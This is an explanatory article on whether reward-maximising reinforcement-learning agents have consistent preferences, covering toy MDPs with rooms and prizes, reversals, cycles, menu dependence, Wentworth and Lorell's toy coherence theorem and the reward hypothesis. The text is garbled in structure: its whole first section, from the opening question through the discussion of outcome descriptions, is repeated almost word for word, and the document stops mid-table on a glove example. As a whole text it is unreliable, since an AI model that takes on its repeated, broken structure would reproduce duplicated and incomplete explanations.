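# How changes to a reward function make a trained agent's choices inconsistent

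## What does it mean for a trained agent to have consistent preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The designer chooses the reward function, the rule that sets the reward for each action, but does not specify what the agent will pursue after training. The usual way to find out is to watch what it chooses.

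Economists have long used choices as evidence of preferences. A shopper who takes an apple when an equally priced orange is available reveals a preference for the apple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice alone, without reference to mental states. This idea applies fairly easily to machines because it relies only on behaviour.

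An agent's preferences are consistent if a single ranking of outcomes accounts for all its choices. An observer who has found such a ranking can use it to predict choices they haven't seen. If no ranking fits, past choices are a less reliable guide, and it is unclear what "the agent's goal" refers to. Some reward functions guarantee a ranking, while others lead even an agent that maximises reward perfectly to reverse an earlier choice, or to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

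### Five rooms and three prizes

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rules for which state follows which action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information about the past that affects what can happen next.

In a small example of an MDP, a hall has four one-way doors, each leading to a room with prizes. The west room holds prizes A and B, the east room B and C, the north room C and A, and the south room all three. The agent picks up one prize and the run ends. Every action has exactly one result, so the MDP is deterministic. The agent receives a reward of 10 for prize C, 8 for A and 5 for B, and nothing for walking. This is a terminal reward, because it depends only on the state in which the run ends. A reward or penalty at any earlier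 step would be an incremental reward.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted. If the successive rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In a task that never ends, the sum can grow without limit unless γ is below 1, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Runs through the rooms always end, so γ could be 1, but with γ at 0.9 it is easier to see what discounting does. Walking from the hall to the west room and taking A earns 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

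The value function gives the best return obtainable from each state. It is easiest to compute backwards. The west room has a value of 8, because A is the best prize there, and every other side room has a value of 10. The hall is one step further back, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. In general, V(s) is the largest achievable sum of the immediate reward and γ times V of the next state. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action that reaches this maximum.

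| State | What the agent can reach in one step | Value | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| West room | A, B | 8 | take A |
| East room | B, C | 10 | take C |
| North room | C, A | 10 | take C |
| South room | A, B, C | 10 | take C |
| Hall | the four rooms | 9 | enter any room with C |

### Reading a preference off a policy

A policy reveals a preference for A over B if it takes A from a state where both are reachable. An experimenter can test for this by starting the agent in the west room. If every run starts in the hall instead, an optimal agent always heads for C and never enters the west room, so the experimenter doesn't learn how it ranks A against B.

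Experiments on trained agents use the same method, but the results are noisier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. The agents received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze, ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. An agent that reaches neither object may not value them, or it may be unable to find its way to them.

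The agents had not met most of those pairs in training, and Brown and Young point out that the training objective doesn't constrain what an agent does in such cases. It also doesn't constrain what the agent does in the west room if the agent only ever trained from the hall, because a policy can earn the maximum return from the hall and still act badly in a room it never visits. The step cost also makes the choices harder to interpret, since a 60–40 split between two objects could reflect a mild preference or just which one happened to be nearer.

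A shortcut with language models is to describe two options and ask which one the model prefers. This gives a stated preference, whereas a revealed preference is inferred from an actual choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes the two, and criticises an earlier experiment for treating a model's answers about hypothetical situations as revealed preferences when the model had no reason to think it was facing an actual choice.

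### How choices can fail to fit a ranking

The simplest failure is a reversal, where the agent chooses A over B in one situation and B over A in another. Suppose a builder adds an annex with the same two prizes as the west room, and the agent takes A in the west room but B in the annex. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* defines inconsistency for a deterministic MDP as making opposite choices from two states that can each reach both options, and bases a theorem about terminal rewards on this definition.

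A cycle, or intransitive preference, requires three choices. For example, an agent might take prize A over prize B in the west room, B over C in the east room, and C over A in the north room. Each choice looks fine on its own, but no ranking of the prizes fits all three choices, because whichever prize is ranked first loses to one of the others.

Menu dependence means that the choice between A and B changes with what else is on offer. The agent takes A in the west room but B in the south room, where C is also available. This breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state for a chooser who picks one item from every menu. If the item picked from a large menu is also on a smaller menu drawn from it, the chooser must pick it there too. Such a chooser's picks fit a ranking if and only if this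 condition holds.

An agent with a cycle over pairs always shows menu dependence once all three prizes are on offer together. In the south room, the agent has to pick one of the three. If it picks A, removing B gives the north room, where it picks C. If it picks B, removing C gives the west room, where it picks A. If it picks C, removing A gives the east room, where it picks B. An experimenter who tests only pairs can therefore find a cycle without seeing any effect of the menu, because no menu had more than two prizes.

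Menu dependence can be sensible in people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a guest stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the guest has learned something about the host from the offer.

An agent is time-inconsistent if it later abandons a plan it earlier ranked best, without having learned anything new. For example, in the hall it ranks "west room, then A" above "west room, then B", but once in the west room it takes B. To detect this, an observer needs some evidence of the plan, such as the agent choosing, in the hall, a passage that leads only to A over an equally long one that leads only to B. The standard human example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. *Rethinking the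 Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) adopts the opposite behaviour as an axiom called dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank two ways of continuing the same just before and just after the action that leads to them.

Finally, the agent may have no settled preference at all. Philosophers call this incompleteness. Completeness, the demand that for any two options at least one is as preferred as the other, is among the four axioms of the best-known theorem on expected utility, that of von Neumann and Morgenstern, as *There are no coherence theorems* sets out. Incompleteness is hard to spot in a policy because a policy always does something. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, makes the same observation about people, who often have to choose before they have finished judging. Suppose the agent in the west room takes A in half its runs and B in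 the other half. That could be indifference. If the experimenter adds a small bonus to A and the split stays at half and half, indifference is a worse explanation, since any bonus should break an exact tie. (Plain randomness in the policy would explain it too.)

### Reward, value and policy

People use "preference" to mean the reward function's ranking of options, the value function's ranking after planning, or the policy's actual choices. These can differ for the same pair of options even when nothing has gone wrong.

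The blogger nostalgebraist gives an example in *a confusion about preference orderings*, using a diagram of three states. The agent likes C best, then A, then B. It is in A and can't move straight to C, but it can move to B and from there to C. Clearly it should go to B, even though it likes B less than A.

A numerical example shows how the reward function and the value function can disagree. Suppose the agent starts with prize A and has two moves before the run ends. It can swap A for B at one counter and B for C at another, but it can't swap A directly for C. It keeps whatever prize it holds at the end, with the same rewards as before (8 for A, 5 for B and 10 for C), and γ is 1. With one move left, an agent holding A does best to keep it and get 8, while an agent holding B can swap it for C and get 10. So the value function with one move left ranks holding B above holding A, even though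 the reward function ranks A above B. As a result, the optimal policy swaps A for B with two moves left but refuses the same swap with one move left.

An observer who logs every swap as a preference will record B over A when the agent has two moves and A over B when it has one, even though the agent has done nothing inconsistent. This reversal disappears if the observer logs final prizes instead. With two moves the agent ends up with C when it could have kept A, and with one move it keeps A when it could have had B. Both outcomes fit a ranking of C first, A second and B third.

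According to nostalgebraist, arguments about rational preference often switch between two readings of an arrow in a preference diagram. On the first, the agent would make the move if it were its only choice and nothing happened afterwards, so an agent that plans will sometimes move against the arrows. On the second, the agent will in fact make the move, so the arrows can't be drawn until we know which moves are available. nostalgebraist favours the first reading, because on the second, an agent that thinks of a clever multi-step plan would count as having changed its preferences about every state along the way. The first reading seems right for the reward function. But revealed preferences are inferred from what the agent does, so anyone measuring them has to remove the effect of planning, for example by comparing only the states where runs end.

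A reward function that gives each prize one number cannot express a cyclic preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. If an agent's choices among prizes do cycle, then either the reward depends on something besides the prize, the agent is failing to maximise its return, or the training signal was never a single number per prize.

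### What counts as the same outcome

All the definitions so far require a way to tell whether two outcomes are the same. That depends on the outcome description, which might be the final state, the final state plus the delay in reaching it, or the whole trajectory of states and actions.

In the earlier cycle, the agent chose A over B in the west room, B over C in the east room, and C over A in the north room. No ranking of the prizes fits these choices, but a utility function can fit them if each outcome is described by the whole path. The agent then chose "west, then A" over "west, then B", "east, then B" over "east, then C", and "north, then C" over "north, then A". These are six different outcomes, and none appears in two comparisons, so the agent maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the three chosen paths and 0 to the others.

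Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, makes this point with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. The choices form a cycle if they express preferences over cities, but if they express preferences over journeys, they show only that the traveller likes a round trip. Any behaviour can be reinterpreted this way, because there is always a utility function that ranks highest the trajectories in which the agent did what it did. Restricting preferences to states doesn't help much, because the traveller comes home older and with new memories, which is strictly speaking a different state. In a later note, Ngo expressed doubt about the definitions used in the argument but stood by its general point.

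Consistency is an empty notion if the observer may pick the description after seeing the choices, because some description will make any choices look consistent. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the question is whether an agent maximises a utility function over something specific, in their case final states, rather than over anything at all. An agent can fail this test once the observer has fixed the description.

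We can also describe outcomes in more detail than the prize alone but less than the full path. Suppose that in each room of the cycle the agent took the nearer prize. Describing outcomes by prize and distance removes the cycle, as the full path does, but it also suggests a rule we can test, which is that the agent goes for the nearer prize. If we move B close to the door of the west room and A to the far end, an agent that follows this rule should now take B. The full-path description makes no such prediction, because the new layout creates new paths that it doesn't cover.

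But some reasonable goals are about paths, so it would be a mistake to rule out longer descriptions altogether. One of Ngo's examples is wanting to write a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years. You couldn't tell whether that had happened by looking at the world at one moment. Commenters on nostalgebraist's post went further and argued that decision theory should take whole histories of the world as its outcomes, and treat histories as equivalent if the agent is indifferent between them. nostalgebraist replied that the theory would then forbid almost nothing. One commenter answered with the example of a person who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays, and pays a dollar to switch every Saturday and Monday. That person is consistent once the description includes the kind of day. But somebody who for next Monday prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and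 red to green is inconsistent even when the description includes the day. I think most readers will find the commenter's argument stronger, but only because shirts and days are features that an observer would have thought of in advance.

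## What does it mean for a trained agent to have consistent preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. The designer chooses the reward function, the rule that sets the reward for each action. The designer does not specify what the agent will aim for after training, and the usual way to find out is to watch what it chooses.

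Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. A shopper who takes an apple over an equally priced orange reveals a preference for the apple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice alone, without reference to mental states. This definition applies fairly easily to machines because it requires only behaviour.

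An agent's preferences are consistent if a single ranking of outcomes accounts for all its choices. An observer who knows this ranking can use it to predict choices that nobody has yet seen. If no ranking fits, past choices predict new ones less reliably, and it becomes unclear what "the agent's goal" refers to. Some reward functions guarantee that a ranking exists, while others lead even an agent that maximises reward perfectly to reverse its choices, or to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

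### Five rooms and three prizes

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything that affects what can happen next.

In a small example, a hall has four one-way doors, each leading to a different room. The west room holds prizes A and B, the east room B and C, the north room C and A, and the south room all three. The run ends when the agent picks up one prize. The MDP is deterministic because every action has exactly one result. Prize C earns a reward of 10, A earns 8, B earns 5, and walking earns nothing. The reward for a prize is a terminal reward because it depends only on the state in which the run ends. A positive or negative reward at any earlier step would be an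 incremental reward.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted. If the successive rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In a task that never ends, the sum can grow without limit unless γ is below 1, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Runs through the rooms always end, so γ could be 1, but with γ at 0.9 it is easier to see what discounting does. Walking from the hall to the west room and taking A earns 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

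The value function gives the best return obtainable from each state. It is easiest to compute backwards. The west room has a value of 8, because A is the best prize there, and every other side room has a value of 10. The hall is one step further back, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. In general, the value V(s) of a state s is the largest achievable sum of the immediate reward and γ times the value of the next state. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action that achieves this maximum.

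| State | What the agent can reach in one step | Value | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| West room | A, B | 8 | take A |
| East room | B, C | 10 | take C |
| North room | C, A | 10 | take C |
| South room | A, B, C | 10 | take C |
| Hall | the four rooms | 9 | enter any room with C |

### Reading a preference off a policy

A policy reveals a preference for A over B if it takes A from a state where both were reachable. An experimenter can test this by starting the agent in the west room and observing which one it takes. If every run starts in the hall instead, an optimal agent always heads for C and never enters the west room, so the experimenter can't learn how it ranks A against B.

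Experiments on trained agents use the same method, but the results are noisier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. The agents received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze together, ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. An agent that reaches neither object may be indifferent to both, or it may be unable to find its way to them.

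Many of those pairs lay outside anything the agents had encountered in training, and Brown and Young point out that the training objective does not constrain what an agent does there. If the agent trained only from the hall, its behavior in the west room is also unconstrained, because a policy can earn the maximum return from the hall and still act badly in a room it never visits. The step cost also makes choices harder to interpret, since a 60–40 split between two objects could reflect a mild preference or just which one was nearer.

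A quicker method with language models is to describe two options and ask which one the model prefers. The answer is a stated preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes stated from revealed preferences, and criticises an earlier experiment for treating a model's answers about hypothetical cases as revealed preferences when the model had little reason to think it faced an actual choice.

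### How choices can fail to fit a ranking

The simplest inconsistency is a reversal, where an agent chooses A over B in one situation and B over A in another. Suppose a builder adds an annex with the same two prizes as the west room, and the agent takes A in the west room but B in the annex. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by Wentworth and Lorell, defines inconsistency in a deterministic MDP as a reversal between two states that can each reach both options, and bases a theorem about terminal rewards on this definition.

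An agent's preferences are intransitive when its choices form a cycle. For example, it might choose prize A over B in the west room, B over C in the east room, and C over A in the north room. Each choice looks fine alone, but no ranking of the prizes fits all three, because the agent passes over each prize for another in one of the rooms, so none can rank first.

Menu dependence means that the choice between A and B changes with what else is on offer. The agent takes A over B in the west room, but in the south room, where C is also available, it takes B. This breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state for a chooser who picks one item from every menu. If the chooser picks an item from a large menu, it must also pick that item from any smaller menu drawn from the large one that still includes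 the item. Such a chooser's picks fit a ranking if and only if this condition holds.

An agent whose choices over pairs form a cycle always shows menu dependence once all three prizes are offered together. In the south room, which offers all three, the agent has to pick one. If it picks A, removing B gives the north room, where it picks C. If it picks B, removing C gives the west room, where it picks A. If it picks C, removing A gives the east room, where it picks B. An experimenter who tests only pairs can therefore find a cycle without seeing any effect of the menu, because no menu in the test has more than two prizes.

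Menu dependence can be sensible in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who stays for tea when the only alternative is going home, but leaves if the host also offers cocaine, because the guest has learned something about the host from the offer.

An agent is time-inconsistent if it abandons a plan it earlier ranked best, having learned nothing new. For example, in the hall it ranks "west room, then A" above "west room, then B", but once in the west room it takes B. To detect this, an observer needs some sign of the plan, such as the agent choosing, in the hall, a passage that leads only to A over an equally long one that leads only to B. The standard human example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in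 Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) makes the opposite behaviour an axiom called dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank two ways of continuing in the same order just before and just after the action that leads to them.

Finally, the agent may have no settled preference at all. Philosophers call this incompleteness. Completeness, the demand that of any two options at least one is as preferred as the other, is among the four axioms of the best-known theorem on expected utility, that of von Neumann and Morgenstern, as *There are no coherence theorems* sets out. Incompleteness is hard to spot in a policy because a policy always does something. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, makes a similar observation about people, who may have to choose before they have finished judging. Suppose the agent in the west room takes A in half its runs and B in the other half.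 That could be indifference. If the experimenter adds a small bonus to A and the split stays at half and half, indifference is a worse explanation, since any bonus should break an exact tie. (Plain randomness in the policy would explain it too.)

### Reward, value and policy

People use "preference" to mean the reward function's ranking of options, the value function's ranking after planning, or the policy's choices. These can disagree about the same pair of options even when nothing has gone wrong.

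In *a confusion about preference orderings*, the blogger nostalgebraist uses a diagram of three states to show that an agent should sometimes move from a state it likes more to one it likes less. The agent likes C best, then A, then B. It is in A and can't move straight to C, but it can move to B and from there to C, so it should go to B.

The reward function and the value function can rank the same prizes differently. Suppose the agent starts with prize A and has two moves before the run ends. It can swap A for B at one counter and B for C at another, but no counter swaps A for C. The agent keeps whatever it holds at the end, γ is 1, and the rewards are the same as before: 8 for A, 5 for B and 10 for C. With one move left, an agent holding A does best to keep it and get 8, while an agent holding B can swap it for C and get 10. So the reward function ranks A above B, but the value function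 with one move left ranks holding B above holding A. The optimal policy therefore swaps A for B when two moves are left but keeps A when only one is left.

An observer who logs every swap as a preference will record B over A on one occasion and A over B on another, even though the agent has done nothing inconsistent. Logging only the final prizes removes this apparent reversal. With two moves, the agent ends up with C when it could have kept A, and with one move, it keeps A when it could have had B. Both choices fit the ranking C, A, B.

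nostalgebraist says that people arguing about rational preference often switch between two readings of an arrow in such a diagram. An arrow might mean that the agent would make the move if it were its only choice and nothing happened afterwards. On this reading, an agent that plans ahead will sometimes move against the arrows. Or an arrow might mean that the agent will in fact make the move, in which case nobody can draw the arrows before knowing which moves are available. nostalgebraist favours the first reading because, on the second, an agent that thinks of a clever multi-step plan would count as having changed its preferences about every state along the way. The first reading seems right for the reward function. But revealed preferences are inferred from what the agent does, so anyone measuring them has to correct for the effect of planning, for example by comparing only the states where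 runs end.

A reward function that gives each prize a single number cannot represent a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A, because numbers are ordered. If an agent's choices among prizes form such a cycle, either its return depends on something besides the prize, it is failing to maximise that return, or the training signal never assigned each prize a single number.

### What counts as the same outcome

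All the definitions so far require a way to tell whether two outcomes are the same. That depends on how we describe an outcome, which might be as the final state, the final state plus the delay in reaching it, or the whole trajectory of states and actions.

The agent in the cycle chooses A over B in the west room, B over C in the east, and C over A in the north, so no ranking of the prizes fits its choices. A utility function can fit them if each outcome is described by the whole path. On that description, the agent chose "west, then A" over "west, then B", "east, then B" over "east, then C", and "north, then C" over "north, then A". These are six different outcomes, and each appears in only one comparison. The agent therefore maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the three chosen paths and 0 to the others.

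Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, illustrates this point with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. These choices form a cycle if they express preferences over cities, but if they express preferences over journeys, they show only that the traveller likes a round trip. Any behaviour can be reinterpreted this way, since there is always a utility function that assigns the highest utility to the trajectories in which the agent did what it did. Restricting preferences to states helps little, because the traveller comes home older and with new memories, which is strictly speaking a different state. Ngo later added a note that expressed doubt about the definitions used in the argument but stood by the argument overall.

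Consistency is an empty notion if the observer may pick the description after seeing the choices. Wentworth and Lorell answer that coherence concerns utility over something specific, in their case final states, and that the idea never included the freedom to reward anything at all. Once the observer has fixed the description, the agent's choices can be inconsistent.

It can also be useful to describe outcomes in more detail than the prize alone but less than the full path. Suppose the agent took the nearer prize in each room of the cycle. Describing outcomes by prize and distance removes the cycle, as the full path does, but it also suggests a rule we can test, that the agent takes the nearer prize. If we move B close to the door of the west room and A to the far end, an agent that follows this rule should now take B. The full-path description gives no such prediction, because the new layout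 creates paths the agent has never chosen between.

Some reasonable goals are about paths, however, so it would be a mistake to rule out longer descriptions altogether. One of Ngo's examples is wanting to write a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years, which can't be checked by looking at the world at a single moment. Commenters on nostalgebraist's post went further and argued that decision theory should take whole histories of the world as its outcomes, treating histories as equivalent if the agent is indifferent between them. nostalgebraist replied that the theory would then forbid almost nothing. One commenter responded with the example of a person who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays, and pays a dollar to switch every Saturday and Monday. That person is consistent once the description includes the kind of day. But somebody who prefers yellow to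 red, green to yellow and red to green for next Monday is inconsistent even when the description includes the day. The example works because colour and day are features an observer would have thought of in advance.

When outcomes depend on chance, even the whole trajectory can leave out something relevant. Pitis gives the example of a run that risked entering a dangerous region but happened to avoid it. Judging that run requires knowing what the agent would have done in the region, which the trajectory does not show. Pitis therefore defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, and includes any relevant history in the state.

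An observer has to decide which differences between outcomes count, because the choices alone don't determine this. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", since any judgment of consistency has to refer to objectives, values or norms outside the choices. For a trained agent, the reward function is one natural outside reference. An observer who knows the reward function has a reason to describe outcomes by prize alone if only the prize affected the reward, and to include the steps if each one reduced it.

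### What the choices leave hidden

Even if an agent's choices fit a ranking, the agent may not have made them by ranking the options. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a decision maker who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and always takes the one on top. An observer who sees the decision maker choose A concludes that A is the preferred candidate, but the decision maker never looked at the contents of the files. Similarly, an agent that always takes the prize on the left would appear to rank the prizes as long as they stayed in the same positions.

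In their other example, a person has a clear notion of what brings happiness but, through some fault, consistently chooses whatever brings the least of it. These choices pass every test of consistency, because minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) similarly warns that an AI model's choices can fit a well-defined utility function even when that function is terrible.

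Philosophers disagree about whether a machine has preferences in any sense beyond its pattern of choices. On the mentalist view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences are states of mind. Machines, like plants and institutions, lack such states, though an observer can still interpret their behaviour as choice. Functionalists attribute preferences wherever the best theory of the behaviour needs them. This disagreement doesn't affect the analysis of reversals and cycles. How the agent produces its choices is a more practical question. A program that looks up a stored move for each room can make the same choices in the original building as one that works out the value of every room before moving. If a door is bricked up, the two may choose differently, because the planner can find another way round while the stored moves stay the same.

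## When does maximising reward guarantee consistent choices?

If every run has the same length and only the final state earns a reward, a perfect reward maximiser's choices among final states will fit a ranking. Wentworth and Lorell's toy coherence theorem (August 2024) makes this precise. "Coherence" is the usual word for consistency in this literature. The proof is a few lines of arithmetic.

### The toy coherence theorem

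The setting is a deterministic MDP that always ends at a fixed time T. The agent sees the whole state at every step, and its policy can depend on both the state and the time. It receives a reward only for the state at time T. Discounting makes no difference because it multiplies every final reward by the same factor.

If all final states earn the same reward, every policy is optimal. Wentworth and Lorell call this the trivial case. They prove that the policies that are optimal only in this case are exactly those whose choices are inconsistent between every pair of final states, either directly or through a chain of other final states. So if no two final states earn the same reward, an optimal policy never reverses its choice between any two of them.

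The proof uses the value function, calculated backwards from the final rewards. Because nothing before time T earns a reward, the value of state s at time t is simply

V(s, t) = the largest V(s′, t+1) among the states s′ reachable from s in one step

and an optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value.

Suppose that two states at the same time step can each reach both X and Y, and that the policy moves to X from one and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first move implies that X is worth at least as much as Y, and the second implies the reverse, so X and Y are worth the same. For example, an agent that takes prize A in the west room and prize B in the annex can be optimal only if the prizes earn equal rewards. If A earns 8 and B earns 5, taking B earns 3 less than taking A would.

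X and Y can also be intermediate states, such as two corridors halfway through the run. Under an optimal policy, the value of a corridor is the reward of the final state that the agent reaches from it. A reversal between two corridors can therefore happen only if the final states at their ends earn equal rewards.

If some reversals force A and B to have equal rewards, and others force B and C to have equal rewards, then A and C must also have equal rewards, even if the agent never chose between them. If these equalities link every final state, all the rewards are the same, which is the trivial case.

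A cycle has the same effect, even without a reversal. Each final state in the cycle must be worth at least as much as the next, so all of them must be worth the same. The theorem therefore holds only if a cycle counts as an inconsistency, as it does in the last step of the proof.

That last step shows that a suitable reward exists whenever the inconsistencies don't force all final states to have the same reward. We put final states that must have equal rewards into one group, and draw an arrow from one group to another if the agent ever chose a state in the first over a state in the second. The arrows can't form a loop, because a loop would have forced the groups to merge. We can therefore number the groups so that each has a higher number than every group it was chosen over. If we use these numbers as the final rewards, the policy is optimal, and with two or more groups the rewards are not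 all the same.

### Staying put and swapping back

Suppose an agent can move between any two of the states A, B and C at every step, or stay where it is, and its policy is always to stay. If this policy is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, because the agent could move from A to B but doesn't. B must be worth at least as much as A for the same reason. This holds for every pair, so the policy is optimal only if all three states earn the same reward.

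An agent can be called inconsistent for doing nothing if its reward depends only on the final state. A person might stay put because they are lazy or because they like what they already have. But laziness is a preference about moving, and liking what you have depends on where you started, so a reward based only on the final state can't represent either.

Suppose the agent always swaps A for B and B for A, although it could keep what it has. This also forces A and B to rank equally. If the agent also always moves from C to A and never moves to C, then A and B form one group that ranks above C. The policy is optimal if A and B each earn 1 and C earns 0. Swapping A and B neither increases nor reduces the agent's reward, and an observer can still predict that the agent will leave C whenever it can.

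The theorem only compares choices made at the same time step, so the apparent reversal in the earlier two-counter example doesn't count as an inconsistency.

### Where the guarantee runs out

An observer can explain any behaviour by claiming that the agent is indifferent between all final states. One way to rule this out is to require the agent to choose at random between tied options. An agent that makes the same choice every time must then have a strict preference, and a single reversal of that preference shows that no terminal reward fits.

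Steve Byrnes pointed out in a comment that the theorem is also uninformative if paths never merge. Suppose every run starts in the same place and the paths branch like a tree, so that only one path leads to each final state. Then whatever path the agent takes is the best way to reach its final state, and some terminal reward makes that path optimal. The agent chooses between any two final states at only one fork, so it can never reverse its choice. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct.

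Whether paths merge depends on what the state includes. Another commenter imagined a building with two prize rooms, either of which an agent can reach from the front door or the side door. The agent goes to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door. If the final state is just the room, these choices are a reversal. If it also includes the agent's route, there are four final states, and a bonus of 3 for going straight ahead can make both choices optimal.

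In principle, the physical world may always keep such a record. Byrnes noted that, given the laws of physics, a preference never to use one's little finger could be rewritten as an extremely complicated preference about air molecules in 2050. He considered this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many different histories can lead to the same end point. For example, an agent that cares only about what a historical ledger contains on 1 January 2050 could do anything it liked for 25 years, then hack into the ledger and change it. It is easier to tell whether a simulated maze keeps such a record, because the programmer has defined the state.

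The proof also fails if the agent can't see the whole state. Suppose two rooms look identical, but the left cupboard holds A in one and B in the other. An agent that is equally likely to be in either room can do no better than always opening the left cupboard. It will take A in one room and B in the other, even though A earns 8 and B earns 5. An observer who can see inside the cupboards would record a reversal.

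Real agents are rarely exactly optimal, but the theorem has an approximate version. If each choice comes within ε of the best obtainable value, a reversal between A and B means that their values differ by at most ε, whereas for an exactly optimal agent they would be equal. If the agent also reverses between B and C, the values of A and C could differ by up to 2ε. A nearly optimal agent can therefore still show small inconsistencies, especially between outcomes that earn similar rewards.

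Maximising reward no longer guarantees consistent choices if the designer can add any reward at earlier steps, since a large enough reward for each action can make any policy optimal.

### From final states to whole trajectories

A weaker guarantee holds when rewards arrive during a trajectory. The trajectory's return is still a single number, so all trajectories from a given starting state can be ranked by return, and an agent that maximises return can't have cyclic preferences over them. When outcomes depend on chance, the same argument applies to probability distributions over trajectories, ranked by expected return. To stay consistent, the agent must keep using the same ranking throughout the run, which some ways of discounting future rewards prevent.

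Any behaviour fits some utility function over trajectories, so this guarantee is informative only if the observer knows the reward function or can restrict its form. The usual restriction is that the reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step.

Conversely, we can ask whether there is always a reward function that expresses the consistent preferences of an agent or its designer. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which preferences this is true for. It considers preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories.

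Their first four conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. One is completeness, described earlier, and the other three are:

- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
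- **Continuity:** if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms can be represented by a utility function over histories, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. We can then define the reward at each step as the change in the history's utility at that step. This reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so it isn't generally Markov.

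A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same step t is added to the start of two histories, A and B. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between them to be multiplied by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from step to step. Since preferences don't come with numbers attached, the axiom expresses this as indifference between two lotteries:

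- "t, then A" with probability 1/(1+γ), and B with probability γ/(1+γ)
- "t, then B" with probability 1/(1+γ), and A with probability γ/(1+γ)

If γ is 1, for example, and the agent is equally likely to get either history, it has no preference about which one has the extra step in front.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function u and a Markov reward r such that

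u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. It is easy to check one direction. If we substitute this formula into the two lotteries, both have an expected utility of (r(t) + γu(A) + γu(B))/(1+γ), so the agent is indifferent between them.

The theorem assumes transitivity, so it can't be used to show that an agent's preferences are free of cycles. It does show that being free of cycles isn't enough for a Markov reward to exist.

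### Consistent goals that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a robot takes one glove from each of two boxes, both of which contain left and right gloves. We want it to end up with one left glove and one right glove. The state records only which box the robot is at, so a Markov reward can give only one number to each kind of glove in each box. Let these numbers be a for a left glove and b for a right glove from the first box, and c for a left glove and d for a right glove from the second, after any discounting.

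| First glove | Second glove | Return | Matching pair? |
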